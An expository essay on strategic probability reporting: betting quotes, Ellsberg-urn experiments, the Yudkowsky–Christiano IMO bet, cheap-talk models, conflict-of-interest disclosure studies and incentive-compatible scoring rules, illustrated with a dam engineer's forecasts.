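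Kythe gives several examples where the starting credence is 50% but the quotes differ. For a coin flip by an independent website, Kythe would quote a narrow range, widened slightly for the risk of not being paid. For whether the tenth digit of pi is even, Kythe would start at "0 at 100", because someone else might count the digits faster, and then narrow the range after counting. For whether the full name of Estonia's head of state has an even number of letters, Kythe would quote a wider range to a European and "0 at 100" to an Estonian.

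A quote of "0 at 100" amounts to a refusal, since nobody can profit by accepting it. It makes sense in the Estonian case because the other person can easily know the answer, so his willingness to bet would be strong evidence about it. Nobody has that advantage on a coin flip by an independent website, so another person's eagerness to bet shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the opponent's knowledge. Kythe mentions bets that tie up money for years, bets large enough to change a person's life, and winners who forget to collect. A refusal alone doesn't show which reason applied.

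More generous odds do not always overcome a person's reluctance to bet against someone who may know more. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, asks when two people with private information will each bet for an event at good enough odds, against it at good enough odds, and neither way at odds in between. As the odds improve for one person, the other becomes more cautious about accepting. If he accepts anyway, he probably has stronger evidence than someone who would accept only better odds. The first person might therefore become less willing to bet as the odds seem to improve. Morris gives a condition on the two people's information that rules this out, so that each has an ordinary range of odds at which they decline to bet.

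### Evidence that people suspect the other side

Most experiments on this subject use a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person first chooses between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black. She then chooses between a prize for drawing either black or yellow and a prize for drawing either red or yellow. Many people choose red first and then black or yellow, picking the known odds both times.

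Preferring red to black suggests that black has a probability below one-third, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" suggests that it is above one-third. So no single set of probabilities makes both choices strictly better. Economists usually explain the pattern as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds.

Suspicion is another possible explanation. Frisch and Baron (1988), in *Ambiguity and rationality*, argue that people can have various rational reasons to let ambiguity affect their choices, and that doing so does not discredit utility theory as a standard of rational choice. The statistician Joseph Kadane offered a similar explanation in 1992 under the title "healthy scepticism". According to Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, he pointed out that Ellsberg's pattern makes sense if people suspect the experimenter of secretly using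 a different procedure from the one described.

A little suspicion can justify avoiding a bet with unknown odds. Suppose a person can bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with an unknown mixture. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has removed all the red balls from the second urn, and otherwise gives red a 50% chance, her chance of winning from it is 40%, so she should choose the first. Experimenters often let people pick the winning colour to remove this suspicion, but that doesn't reassure someone who fears that the experimenter will cheat after hearing her choice.

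Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine that the person offering the bets knew no more about the urn than they did, so that the offers carried no information. Dominiak and Duersch say they know of no experiment that fully meets his conditions. The experimenter often fills the urn and also pays the winners, so a participant could reasonably see the experimenter as an opponent.

To test this, Dominiak and Duersch varied the interests of the person who filled the urn. Their experiment in Heidelberg had 169 participants, of whom 104 chose bets. Each urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow, and each winning bet paid €4. In the friendly version, another participant filled the urn and received the same amount as the bettor. In the opposed version, the filler received €12 minus the bettor's winnings. In the standard version, the experimenter filled the urn and did not say how.

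| Who filled the urn | People who chose the known odds both times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A participant with the same interests | 7 of 31 | 22.6% |
| A participant with opposed interests | 16 of 33 | 48.5% |
| The experimenter | 23 of 40 | 57.5% |

If the filler's interests made no difference, a gap this large between the friendly and opposed versions would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The standard version also differed clearly from the friendly one, but not from the opposed one. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people treat the ordinary Ellsberg task as a game against the experimenter. That goes a little further than the data, since a real difference of nine percentage points between the standard and opposed versions would be hard to detect in groups this size.

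Choosing the known odds both times protected people from a hostile filler, because they would win €4 on average whatever the urn contained. A person who favoured black both times would average €5.33 if all 20 unknown balls were black, but only €2.67 if they were all yellow. In the friendly version, that gamble was more attractive because the filler also wanted to match the colour. Participants tried to coordinate on a colour but failed, and they earned slightly less than they could have expected from choosing at random. The fall in cautious bets may therefore reflect attempts to cooperate as well as reduced suspicion.

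Almost half of those facing an opposed filler still favoured one colour, which Dominiak and Duersch had not predicted. They suggest that some participants may have ignored the filler altogether. A 2003 study by Anton Kühberger and Josef Perner, which they also mention, had broadly similar results, but its participants only imagined playing with or against the person who filled an urn.

Other explanations of Ellsberg's pattern do not require an opponent. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky attributed it to "comparative ignorance", people's discomfort at betting on something they know less about than a contrasting case. Arlo-Costa and Helzner dispute this in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (2005) and favour an explanation closer to Ellsberg's own. Dominiak and Duersch's result doesn't settle that argument, but it is good evidence that some people consider the motives of whoever controls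 the urn.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how an expert would quote odds. Its participants chose between bets with fixed prizes and never named a price. The person who filled the urn knew more than they did, but had to fill it without knowing their bets. The engineer's rival has a greater advantage because he chooses his side after hearing her number.

### The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

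Forecasters sometimes state only one end of a range, saying that a probability is "at least" or "at most" some figure. In a quote for a bet, "at least 16%" would be like naming a price at which one would buy but not one at which one would sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who research the risks of advanced AI, ran into this problem in late 2021.

Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with large economic effects along the way. Yudkowsky thought sudden breakthroughs were more plausible. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about technology, but they had trouble finding one they disagreed on. Yudkowsky feared that both would answer near-term questions by extending existing trends, and so give similar numbers despite their different views of the long run.

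One candidate was a computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Christiano suggested a probability of 1/3 that this would happen before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year. Yudkowsky said the figure was higher than he might have hoped, and asked whether it was an upper bound or Christiano's actual probability. The difference matters because someone who thinks the chance is 5% can truthfully say it is no more than 1/3. Christiano replied that such a proof would not surprise him much, but did not say which he had meant.

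They had more success with the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The question was whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025. When someone told Yudkowsky that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar achievement at about 8%, he said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano began with less than 4%. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem in one of the contests.

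Christiano said he was trying to ignore anything he knew about which problems AI companies planned to work on. But he admitted that he had an incentive to use such knowledge, and that Yudkowsky had no particular reason to trust him not to. Yudkowsky said that the size of their disagreement made him nervous and that Christiano's low number had probably moved his own considered estimate somewhat. He still thought they should compare the estimates they had before hearing each other's. By contrast, an engineer who quotes separate buying and selling prices allows in advance for what she would learn from her rival's disagreement.

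Christiano set out the terms in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky were wagering credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. Under this version of the logarithmic score, a forecaster gains one bit on another by giving twice as much probability to what happened. If Yudkowsky's number was exactly 16% and an AI could win gold, he would gain one bit, because 16% is twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI could, Christiano would gain only about one-eighth of a bit, because his 92% is not much more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

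A lower bound left these amounts open. If Yudkowsky's credence was really 40%, a gold medal would earn him 2.3 bits, while a failure would earn Christiano about 0.6. Someone who had said only "at least 16%" could claim the larger credit after a success but say after a failure that he had committed only to 16%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit if he won, so he asked him to state a higher probability in advance, which would also give Christiano more credit if no AI could win gold. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano announced that he would treat the prediction as "16% flat".

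The bound could have given Yudkowsky an advantage, but nothing in the exchange shows that he chose it for that reason. He said he would have to think more and look into the subject before he could say how far above 16% he was, which is a plausible explanation from someone responding quickly to another forecast. Once Christiano had fixed the figure at 16%, if Yudkowsky's true credence was higher, the bound could only reduce the credit he received after a success.

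In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard. A prediction market that a reader had set up on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky had won one bit on the agreed terms. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano had written in a footnote that neither had considered the question carefully enough for the result to change other people's opinions of either man much.

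## Estimates given to a decision maker or to two opposed audiences

The safety official wants the engineer's probability estimate so that he can decide whether to drain the reservoir. If she earns nothing for accuracy and he cannot check her answer, she will care about the number only because of what he will do with it, unless she values honesty for its own sake.

### An official who believes the number

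Draining the reservoir costs £5 million and would prevent a failure. The official counts a failure as a loss of £10 million, so he would drain the reservoir only if the probability of failure were at least 50%. The engineer also counts the damage to the river and puts the loss at £25 million, so her threshold is 20%. If they agreed that the probability was between 20% and 50%, they would still disagree about whether to drain the reservoir.

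If the decision maker takes the engineer's number at face value, she has a reason to misstate her credence only when it lies between her threshold for draining the reservoir, 20%, and his, 50%. At 10% neither wants to drain it, and at 60% both do, so in either case she can report her true credence. At 30% she wants it drained, but he would leave it full if she told him the truth, so she says 50%. She has to add almost 30 points if her credence is just above 20%, but only one if it is 49%.

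The direction of the shading depends on the expert's stake. If she owned shares in the operating company and opposed draining at any probability below 70%, she would report any credence between 50% and 70% as just under 50%. But in a bet, she shades toward the opinion she expects her rival to hold, whatever she thinks should happen to the dam.

The engineer has to shade her estimate further if she is unsure of the official's threshold. Suppose she knows only that it lies between 40% and 80%. Each point she adds within that range makes draining more likely, and she loses nothing by adding it as long as he believes her. An engineer whose credence is 30% would therefore say 80%.

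### An official who allows for her motives

An official who knows that she would drain the reservoir at 20% should not believe her when she says 50%. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when both sides reason this way. In their model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges her information falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

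Suppose the official initially thinks the engineer's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. At any credence above 20%, she wants the reservoir drained and will say whatever achieves that, so he cannot tell 30% from 90%. He can learn only whether she wants him to act, which is at most one bit of information. If she says "drain it", he infers that her credence is between 20% and 100%, with an average of 60%. That is above his threshold of 50%, so he drains the reservoir. If she says "leave it", the average is 10%, so he leaves it full.

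If the official's threshold were 70%, an average of 60% would not be enough, and he would leave the reservoir full whatever the engineer said. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. If her threshold *s* is lower than his threshold *t*, he will follow her advice to drain only if (1 + *s*)/2 is at least *t*. With a threshold of 70%, he would follow it only if her threshold were at least 40%.

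The decision maker cannot recover the lost information by demanding a higher number. If he announces that he will act only on reports of 85% or more, engineers who privately put the probability above 20% will say 85%.

An expert can be a little more precise when the decision has more than two options. Suppose the official lowers the water by a percentage equal to his estimate of the probability of failure, while the engineer always wants it lowered by a further 12.5 points. Each one's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred level. According to Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, she can credibly say only whether her credence is below or above 25%. The official responds by lowering the water by 12.5% or 62.5%, the average credence in each range. An engineer with a credence of 30% would like 42.5%,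 but she accepts 62.5% because 12.5% is further away.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert who wanted the decision maker's estimate to be 5 percentage points higher than her own could send three messages, indicating that her credence was below 13%, from 13% to 47%, or above 47%. If she wanted it to be 25 or more points higher, she could communicate nothing about her credence.

### The cost to honest experts

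The official may face a mixture of honest and strategic engineers without knowing which is which. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with credences spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Half always state their credences. The other half will state whatever probability gets the reservoir drained if their credence is above 20%. The official's threshold is again 70%.

Of the 500 honest engineers, 150 have credences above 70%, with an average of 85%. Of the 500 strategic engineers, 400 have credences above 20%, with an average of 60%, and all 400 will claim at least 70%. The average credence behind a report of 70% or more is therefore about 67%, which is too low for the official to act on. If he listened only to reports of 95% or more, the same 400 strategic engineers would say 95%, but only 25 honest engineers would report that much, and the average would fall to about 62%.

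An honest engineer with a credence of 95% therefore cannot get the reservoir drained, even though the official would drain it if he knew what she believed. The strategic engineers are also worse off, because they would rather he drained the reservoir at credences above 70% than never, but none of them can convince him that they would report a credence of 30% truthfully. This problem is one reason to pay experts for accuracy.

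An engineer who only wants the official to know the truth may also start to shade her estimates. If the official subtracts 20 points from every estimate she reports, he will treat an honest 75% as 55%, so she has to say 95% to make him believe 75%. If he later learned that she had said 95% when she believed 75%, he would take it as confirmation that he had been right to discount her estimates.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

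A second audience can make an expert more or less honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states is true and talks to two listeners, who each then choose one of two actions. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each listener's action. Her claims are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody, cannot be verified, and do not themselves change her payoff.

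An expert can speak credibly to one listener in private if, in both states, she does at least as well when that listener knows the truth as when he is misled. In public, she needs only to do at least as well across both listeners combined, so she can lose something by being honest with one if she gains enough from the other.

Suppose the engineer works for the company that runs the dam and knows whether it is weak or sound. The company's insurer will charge £2 million more if it thinks the dam is weak. A government fund will pay for repairs if it thinks the dam is weak, and those repairs are worth £5 million to the company if the dam is weak but only £1 million if it is sound. In private she would always tell the insurer that the dam is sound and the fund that it is weak, so neither should believe her. In public she has to give them the same answer, and she does better by being honest whether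 the dam is weak or sound. If it is weak, saying so costs the company £2 million in insurance but brings £5 million of repairs. If it is sound, claiming that it is weak would still cost £2 million in insurance but bring repairs worth only £1 million.

The table compares this with the case where the second listener is the company's own repair crew, and she wants the crew to know the truth. Each sum is the company's gain from telling the truth rather than lying, in millions of pounds, with the insurer's part first.

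| Listeners | If the dam is weak | If the dam is sound | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and repair fund | −2 + 5 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Honest |
| Insurer and repair crew | −2 + 5 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Honest |
| Insurer with an £8 million surcharge, and repair crew | −8 + 5 = −3 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Not credible |

With the repair fund, she can speak credibly to both listeners together but to neither alone, which Farrell and Gibbons call "mutual discipline". With the smaller surcharge, the repair crew's presence keeps her honest with the insurer. With the larger surcharge, the insurer's presence makes her public statements useless to the crew, although she would tell the crew the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and suggest letters of recommendation as an example, since a referee may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

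In their model, if the engineer would be honest with each listener in private, she would also be honest with both in public, so subversion cannot work in both directions. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possible types of speaker, a speaker can sometimes convey information in private even though nothing she says in public is credible. For example, an engineer might be able to tell one audience credibly only whether the risk is low, and the other only whether it is high. In public, each audience would also hear the distinction meant for the other, and her reasons to lie about it could destroy the credibility of both distinctions.

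Some experimental evidence suggests that adding a second audience changes communication between a sender and the first audience. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play cheap-talk games in a laboratory and found this effect.

### "One in ten" and "90% safe"

The two campaigners want to use the engineer's estimate to persuade other people, not to make a decision about the dam themselves. If she puts the chance of failure at 10%, the campaigner who wants the dam demolished will quote it as "one in ten", and the one who wants to keep it will call the dam "90% safe". Both are accurate, and a reader who hears one can work out the other.

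If the engineer depends on the goodwill of both campaigners, their opposing wishes will not necessarily keep her honest. In the insurance example, she was honest in public because the repairs were worth more to the company if the dam was really weak. Each campaigner, however, may want the same quotation whatever she has found. If pleasing each one is worth a fixed amount to her, the pressures cancel only if those amounts are equal. Otherwise she does best to favour the campaigner who can do more for her.

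She could give a range instead, such as 5% to 20%. One campaigner can then say that the chance is "as high as one in five" and the other that it may be only one in twenty, so both have a better quotation than before. The range may also describe her belief more accurately, since her credence was never as precise as 10%. An official with a threshold of 50% is unaffected, because he would leave the reservoir full at any probability in the range. But if his threshold is 15%, he has to guess, because he would leave it full if he used the midpoint and drain it if he used the upper end. If she knows that he uses the upper end, she can influence his decision by choosing how far to extend the range, without stating a central estimate that she disbelieves.

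A less precise statement can also be more credible. Farrell and Gibbons describe a study in which Jeremy Stein applied Crawford and Sobel's model to the US Federal Reserve's statements about its future policy. He found that the statements could be credible but not completely precise. Similarly, an engineer may be able to convince an official that her credence is below 25%, even if nobody would believe her if she said "22%".

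A phrase such as "unlikely, but a real possibility" gives the campaigners no number to quote. One might take it to mean 20% and the other 2%, so each could believe that the expert was on their side. The phrase also protects her afterwards, because she can point to "unlikely" if the dam holds and to "a real possibility" if it fails. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such deniability matters both to advisers who mislead on purpose and to those who are biased without realising it. But nobody can calculate a Brier score for the phrase, and the official still doesn't know whether her estimate is above or below his threshold.

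Saying nothing can be even more attractive. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Both may stay with the firm if each thinks she has an even chance, but one will leave if he tells them the truth. A boss who wants to keep both does best to remain "inscrutable". Similarly, the engineer might keep the support of both campaigners as long as each can hope that she agrees with them.

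However, the official may learn something from her silence. If he knows that engineers who want the reservoir drained always speak up, he should treat silence as advice to leave it full. In the earlier example with thresholds of 20% and 50%, the silent engineers would have an average credence of 10%. If engineers stay silent merely to avoid trouble, he learns nothing from their silence, and the estimates he does receive may have a skewed average, because they come disproportionately from engineers willing to argue about dams.

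### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

The official might ask the engineer to declare her stake before she gives her estimate. He could then discount the estimate accordingly, and she might be embarrassed to exaggerate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether such disclosure works by having students advise each other on the value of jars of coins.

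Cain gives the details in a dissertation with the same main title. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned up to $5 for accuracy. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with these conflicted advisers saw a note, in large bold type under the suggestion, about how the adviser was paid. All advisers also recorded their own best estimate, for which they could earn up to $2.

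| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

(The third row differs slightly from the gap between the first two because some answers were missing.)

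The advisers' own estimates make it possible to separate shading from motivated belief. Those with a conflict of interest privately valued the jars at just over $1 more than other advisers did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra exaggeration was therefore shading, and disclosure more than doubled the gap between what conflicted advisers believed and what they said. The effect on estimators is harder to interpret because participants tended to underestimate the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth.

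A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had information about comparable sales and tax valuations that the estimators lacked, and each adviser worked with the same estimator on all four houses. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested prices that averaged $31,351 above their own estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, the average gap was $51,562. Advisers' own estimates averaged about $203,000 to $204,000 in both groups, much the same as those of advisers with no conflict, so there was little sign that the conflict had biased what they believed.

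The estimators who saw the disclosure became more suspicious and reduced the suggested prices by an average of $25,609, compared with $11,216 without it. This extra discount of about $14,400 was smaller than the extra exaggeration of about $20,200. Estimators earned an average of $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations. An adviser who expects the other person to discount her estimate may exaggerate to compensate, as the engineer did when she said 95% so that it would be understood as 75%. She may also feel morally permitted to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

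Warnings may also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another study described by Cain, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, and others read that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

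Sunita Sah later repeated Cain and colleagues' house-price study and again found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. As in the original, there was little or no evidence that recipients gave higher or less accurate estimates with disclosure, but when she combined the data from both studies, recipients earned less with it. In other experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), she found that disclosure could increase or reduce bias. It reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, so the effect depended on whether they thought clients' interests or their own came first.

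Cain and Banker discuss this and two other lines of research that are more favourable to disclosure. In one, recipients got feedback and advisers could build reputations; in the other, recipients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these studies often knew the right answer within a narrow range, which made lies unrealistically easy to detect. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a side in this dispute, but the objection is relevant to the dam because, even after a failure, nobody can prove that the engineer's credence was not 10%.

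Reputation and competition do not always solve the problem either. In another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*) found that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had reputations to protect, though disclosure might be unnecessary if they had to compete for clients. But experts who compete to influence one decision may behave differently. Minozzi and Woon (*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, 2016) had two senders with private preferences send messages to the same receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on.

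### People who are more honest than the theory predicts

The models above assume that the engineer will say anything that gets her what she wants. Cai and Wang tested how closely people's behavior fits this assumption, using a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed the number only to the sender. The sender sent a message about it to the receiver, who picked a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was a fixed amount above it. Both players knew this amount, so the conflict of interest was fully disclosed. The main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two people played each other more than once.

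The table shows correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium.

| Extra amount the sender wanted | Secret number and message: predicted | Observed | Secret number and choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
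| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, senders revealed less as the conflict grew. But in all except the mildest conflict, they revealed more than they would have if they cared only about their earnings. In the largest conflict, their messages still contained some information, although the theory predicts none. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that people learned to behave differently, even over 31 rounds. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

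This extra honesty did not help the receivers in the largest conflict, because they trusted the messages too much. When a sender said 5, the secret number was 3.25 on average, and 44% of the time it was 1. Receivers averaged 65.8 points a round, but they could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Similarly, an official who does not discount a partly honest engineer's number enough could do worse than if he ignored it.

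In an experiment published in 2005, Uri Gneezy found that people also consider how much a lie will hurt the listener. Only the sender knew how two options would divide some money between the sender and a receiver. The sender then claimed to the receiver that one option would pay the receiver more. When a successful lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When the gain was still $1 but the receiver would lose $10, 17% lied. When both amounts were $10, 52% did.

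These experiments are better evidence that many people dislike lying for money than that experts will honestly report how likely they believe an event is. The senders knew a definite fact, and Cai and Wang's receivers found out after each round whether the message had been true. But an engineer can tell herself that 30% is as reasonable as 10%, and nobody can check which she believed. Gneezy's senders also knew that a lie would harm the person who trusted it. An engineer who thinks the official's threshold is dangerously high may believe that exaggerating will save lives, so reluctance to harm others might not restrain her.

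## Paying for accuracy when the expert cares about the outcome

If conscience does not keep the engineer honest, the official can pay her for accuracy. He could offer her £100 minus £100 times her Brier loss, so that stating *r* when her credence is *p* costs her £100 × (*r* − *p*)² on average. A misstatement of five points would cost her 25p, and one of 20 points £4. Whether that is enough to deter her depends on what she gains by misstating her credence. Suppose for now that a test will later show whether the dam would have failed if left full, so the official can score her whatever he decides.

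### The score against the stake

Sometimes influence rises smoothly with the number. If the official sets the repair budget in proportion to the stated probability, each extra point might be worth 10p to the engineer, or £10 for the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Let *k* be the payment attached to the Brier score and *b* the value to her of moving the number from 0 to 1. Leaving out what she cannot change, she maximizes

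−*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *br*.

The slope is −2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *b*, which is zero at *r* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*). With *k* = 100 and *b* = 10, an engineer who believes the probability is 10% reports 15%. The five extra points gain her 50p worth of influence and cost her 25p in expected score. A sixth point would gain her another 10p but cost another 11p.

Every expert with this stake adds the same five points, unless that would take the estimate above 100%, so an official who knew the stake could subtract those points. The official could also halve the shading by doubling the payment for accuracy.

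The calculation changes if the official drains the reservoir whenever the stated number is at least 50%, and draining is worth £10 to the engineer. A number between her credence and 50% would lower her expected score without getting the reservoir drained, so she states either her credence or exactly 50%. For a threshold *t*, she gains by stating *t* whenever the expected loss, *k*(*t* − *p*)², is less than *b*. This happens when her credence is less than √(*b*/*k*) below *t*, which is about 32 percentage points here. An engineer with a credence of 30% gives up £4 in expected score to gain £10. With a credence of 10%, she would have to give up £16, so she reports 10%.

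The payment lets the official believe any number below 18% or above 50%. But if she reports exactly 50%, he learns only that her credence is between 18% and 50%. Raising the threshold would again give engineers a new number to aim for.

The official also has to pay more to limit shading when there is a threshold. Keeping shading within five points takes a payment of 10 times the expert's stake if influence is smooth and 400 times if there is a threshold. For an engineer who stands to gain £10,000 from the decision, the payment would be £100,000 in the first case and £4 million in the second.

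### Subtracting the stake

Offsetting an expert's stake in the outcome may be cheaper than paying enough for accuracy to outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out how to do this, using the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

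To apply the remedy to the dam, the official estimates what each decision is worth to the engineer and announces a proper score. She states a probability, and he drains the reservoir or leaves it full as he normally would. Once the outcome is known, he calculates her score and subtracts the value to her of the decision he made. This deduction cancels her benefit from the decision, so only the score influences her answer. If her credence is 30% and she says 50%, she gains £10 from the draining, loses £10 in the deduction, and is £4 worse off for misstating her credence.

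Boutilier first considers a more generous rule, which pays the expert the difference between what her favourite decision would have brought her and what the actual decision did. This removes her reason to lie but gives her no reason to be exact, because many different estimates earn the same payment. The essential part is subtracting what the actual decision brought her, and any proper score can supply the rest of the payment. Every rule under which honesty is the best policy has this form.

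The engineer does not need to know the official's threshold. He can promise to deduct from her payment whatever his decision is worth to her, and she only has to be able to check afterwards what he decided. However, she may prefer not to answer. If she expects him to drain the reservoir without her advice, she can keep her £10 by staying silent. To be sure she takes part, he may have to raise her payment by as much as the largest difference his choice could make to her. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision maker's, or employees he can order to answer.

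The official also has to know what each decision is worth to the engineer under each outcome. He can't rely on her answer, because if she understates her stake, she keeps the part he fails to deduct. And if she wants the reservoir drained because she fears for the people downstream, he would have to put a monetary value on that concern.

Suppose he knows only that draining is worth between £8 and £12 to her, and he deducts £10. He may be wrong by as much as £2, which would give her a reason to shade her estimate by up to √(2/100), or about 14 points. She will overstate credences just below 50% if he deducted too little, and understate credences just above 50% if he deducted too much. The maximum shading grows with the square root of his error, so he would have to know her stake to within a penny to keep it below one point.

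Boutilier proves a general version of this. If the decision maker knows each value to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if he always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. The harm is also limited, because the expert has reason to misreport only near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent. In the earlier example, draining costs £5 million and a failure £10 million. If the official drains because of shading when the expert's true credence is 36%, he spends £5 million to avoid an expected loss of £3.6 million. At 49% he would waste only £100,000. Boutilier suggests a score that penalises misstatements most near the thresholds that matter most to the decision maker.

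Another suggestion is to remove the sharp threshold, so that the chance of draining rises gradually with the stated probability. The engineer's problem then resembles the smooth case, where she added five points instead of as many as 32. The drawback is that the official sometimes takes the decision he thinks is worse.

### Forecasts about options not taken

The forecaster in Boutilier's example can expect a score wherever the mayor holds her ceremony, because people will see whether it rains. But if the official drains the reservoir, nobody will learn whether the dam would otherwise have failed, so he can't score the engineer's forecast without the later test assumed above.

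If the expert's forecast is scored only when the reservoir stays full, she has a reason to shade it even if she has no stake in the dam. Suppose the decision-maker fines her £100 times her Brier loss, but charges nothing if he drains the reservoir. If she thinks the dam has a 10% chance of failing, she expects to lose £9 by being honest, but if she says 50%, he drains the reservoir and she loses nothing. Now suppose he instead pays her £100 minus that fine, and pays nothing if he drains the reservoir. If she thinks the chance is 60% and says so, he drains it and she gets nothing. If she says 49%, he leaves it full and she can expect about £75.

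Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a related problem, in which a decision maker asks how likely each of several options is to succeed, picks the one with the highest number, and sees only how that one turns out. Suppose the engineer thinks that one repair has a 60% chance of working and another has a 10% chance. If the official scores her honest forecast for the repair he tries, her expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the first repair but only 0.09 for the second, because she is surer of its result. So she says that the first repair has no chance and gives her honest forecast of 10% for the second. The official then chooses the second repair, which she thinks has a 90% chance of failing.

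Later work, including papers by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash, developed a remedy that randomizes the decision. The official could use the repair with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. He then divides the engineer's loss by the probability of choosing the repair he used, which multiplies her loss by ten when he uses the lower-ranked repair. Her expected loss is now the sum of the expected losses on both forecasts, whichever she ranks higher. It is 0.33 if she reports honestly and 0.69 if she tells the lie in the last paragraph.

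For this to work, the official must be willing to use the worse repair when the draw requires it. He can make such draws rarer, but the multiplier then grows. If they come up one time in a hundred, an engineer could owe a hundred times the normal penalty. If the official has only one expert and only wants to choose the better repair, he could instead pay her a fixed bonus if the chosen repair works. She would then rank the better repair first, but he would have no reason to believe her figure for the other one.

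### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can also change the probability it describes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which may cause inflation by making people buy goods before prices rise. In Chan's first model, the actual probability moves part of the way toward the forecast.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the company running the dam will go bankrupt. Lenders read her forecasts, so the actual chance moves a tenth of the way from 10% toward whatever she says. If she says 10%, nothing changes, and her forecast is correct. But she can improve her expected Brier score by saying 5%, because this reassures the lenders and reduces the chance of bankruptcy to 9.5%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. If her initial credence is above 50%, she does best to overstate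 the risk, which makes bankruptcy more likely.

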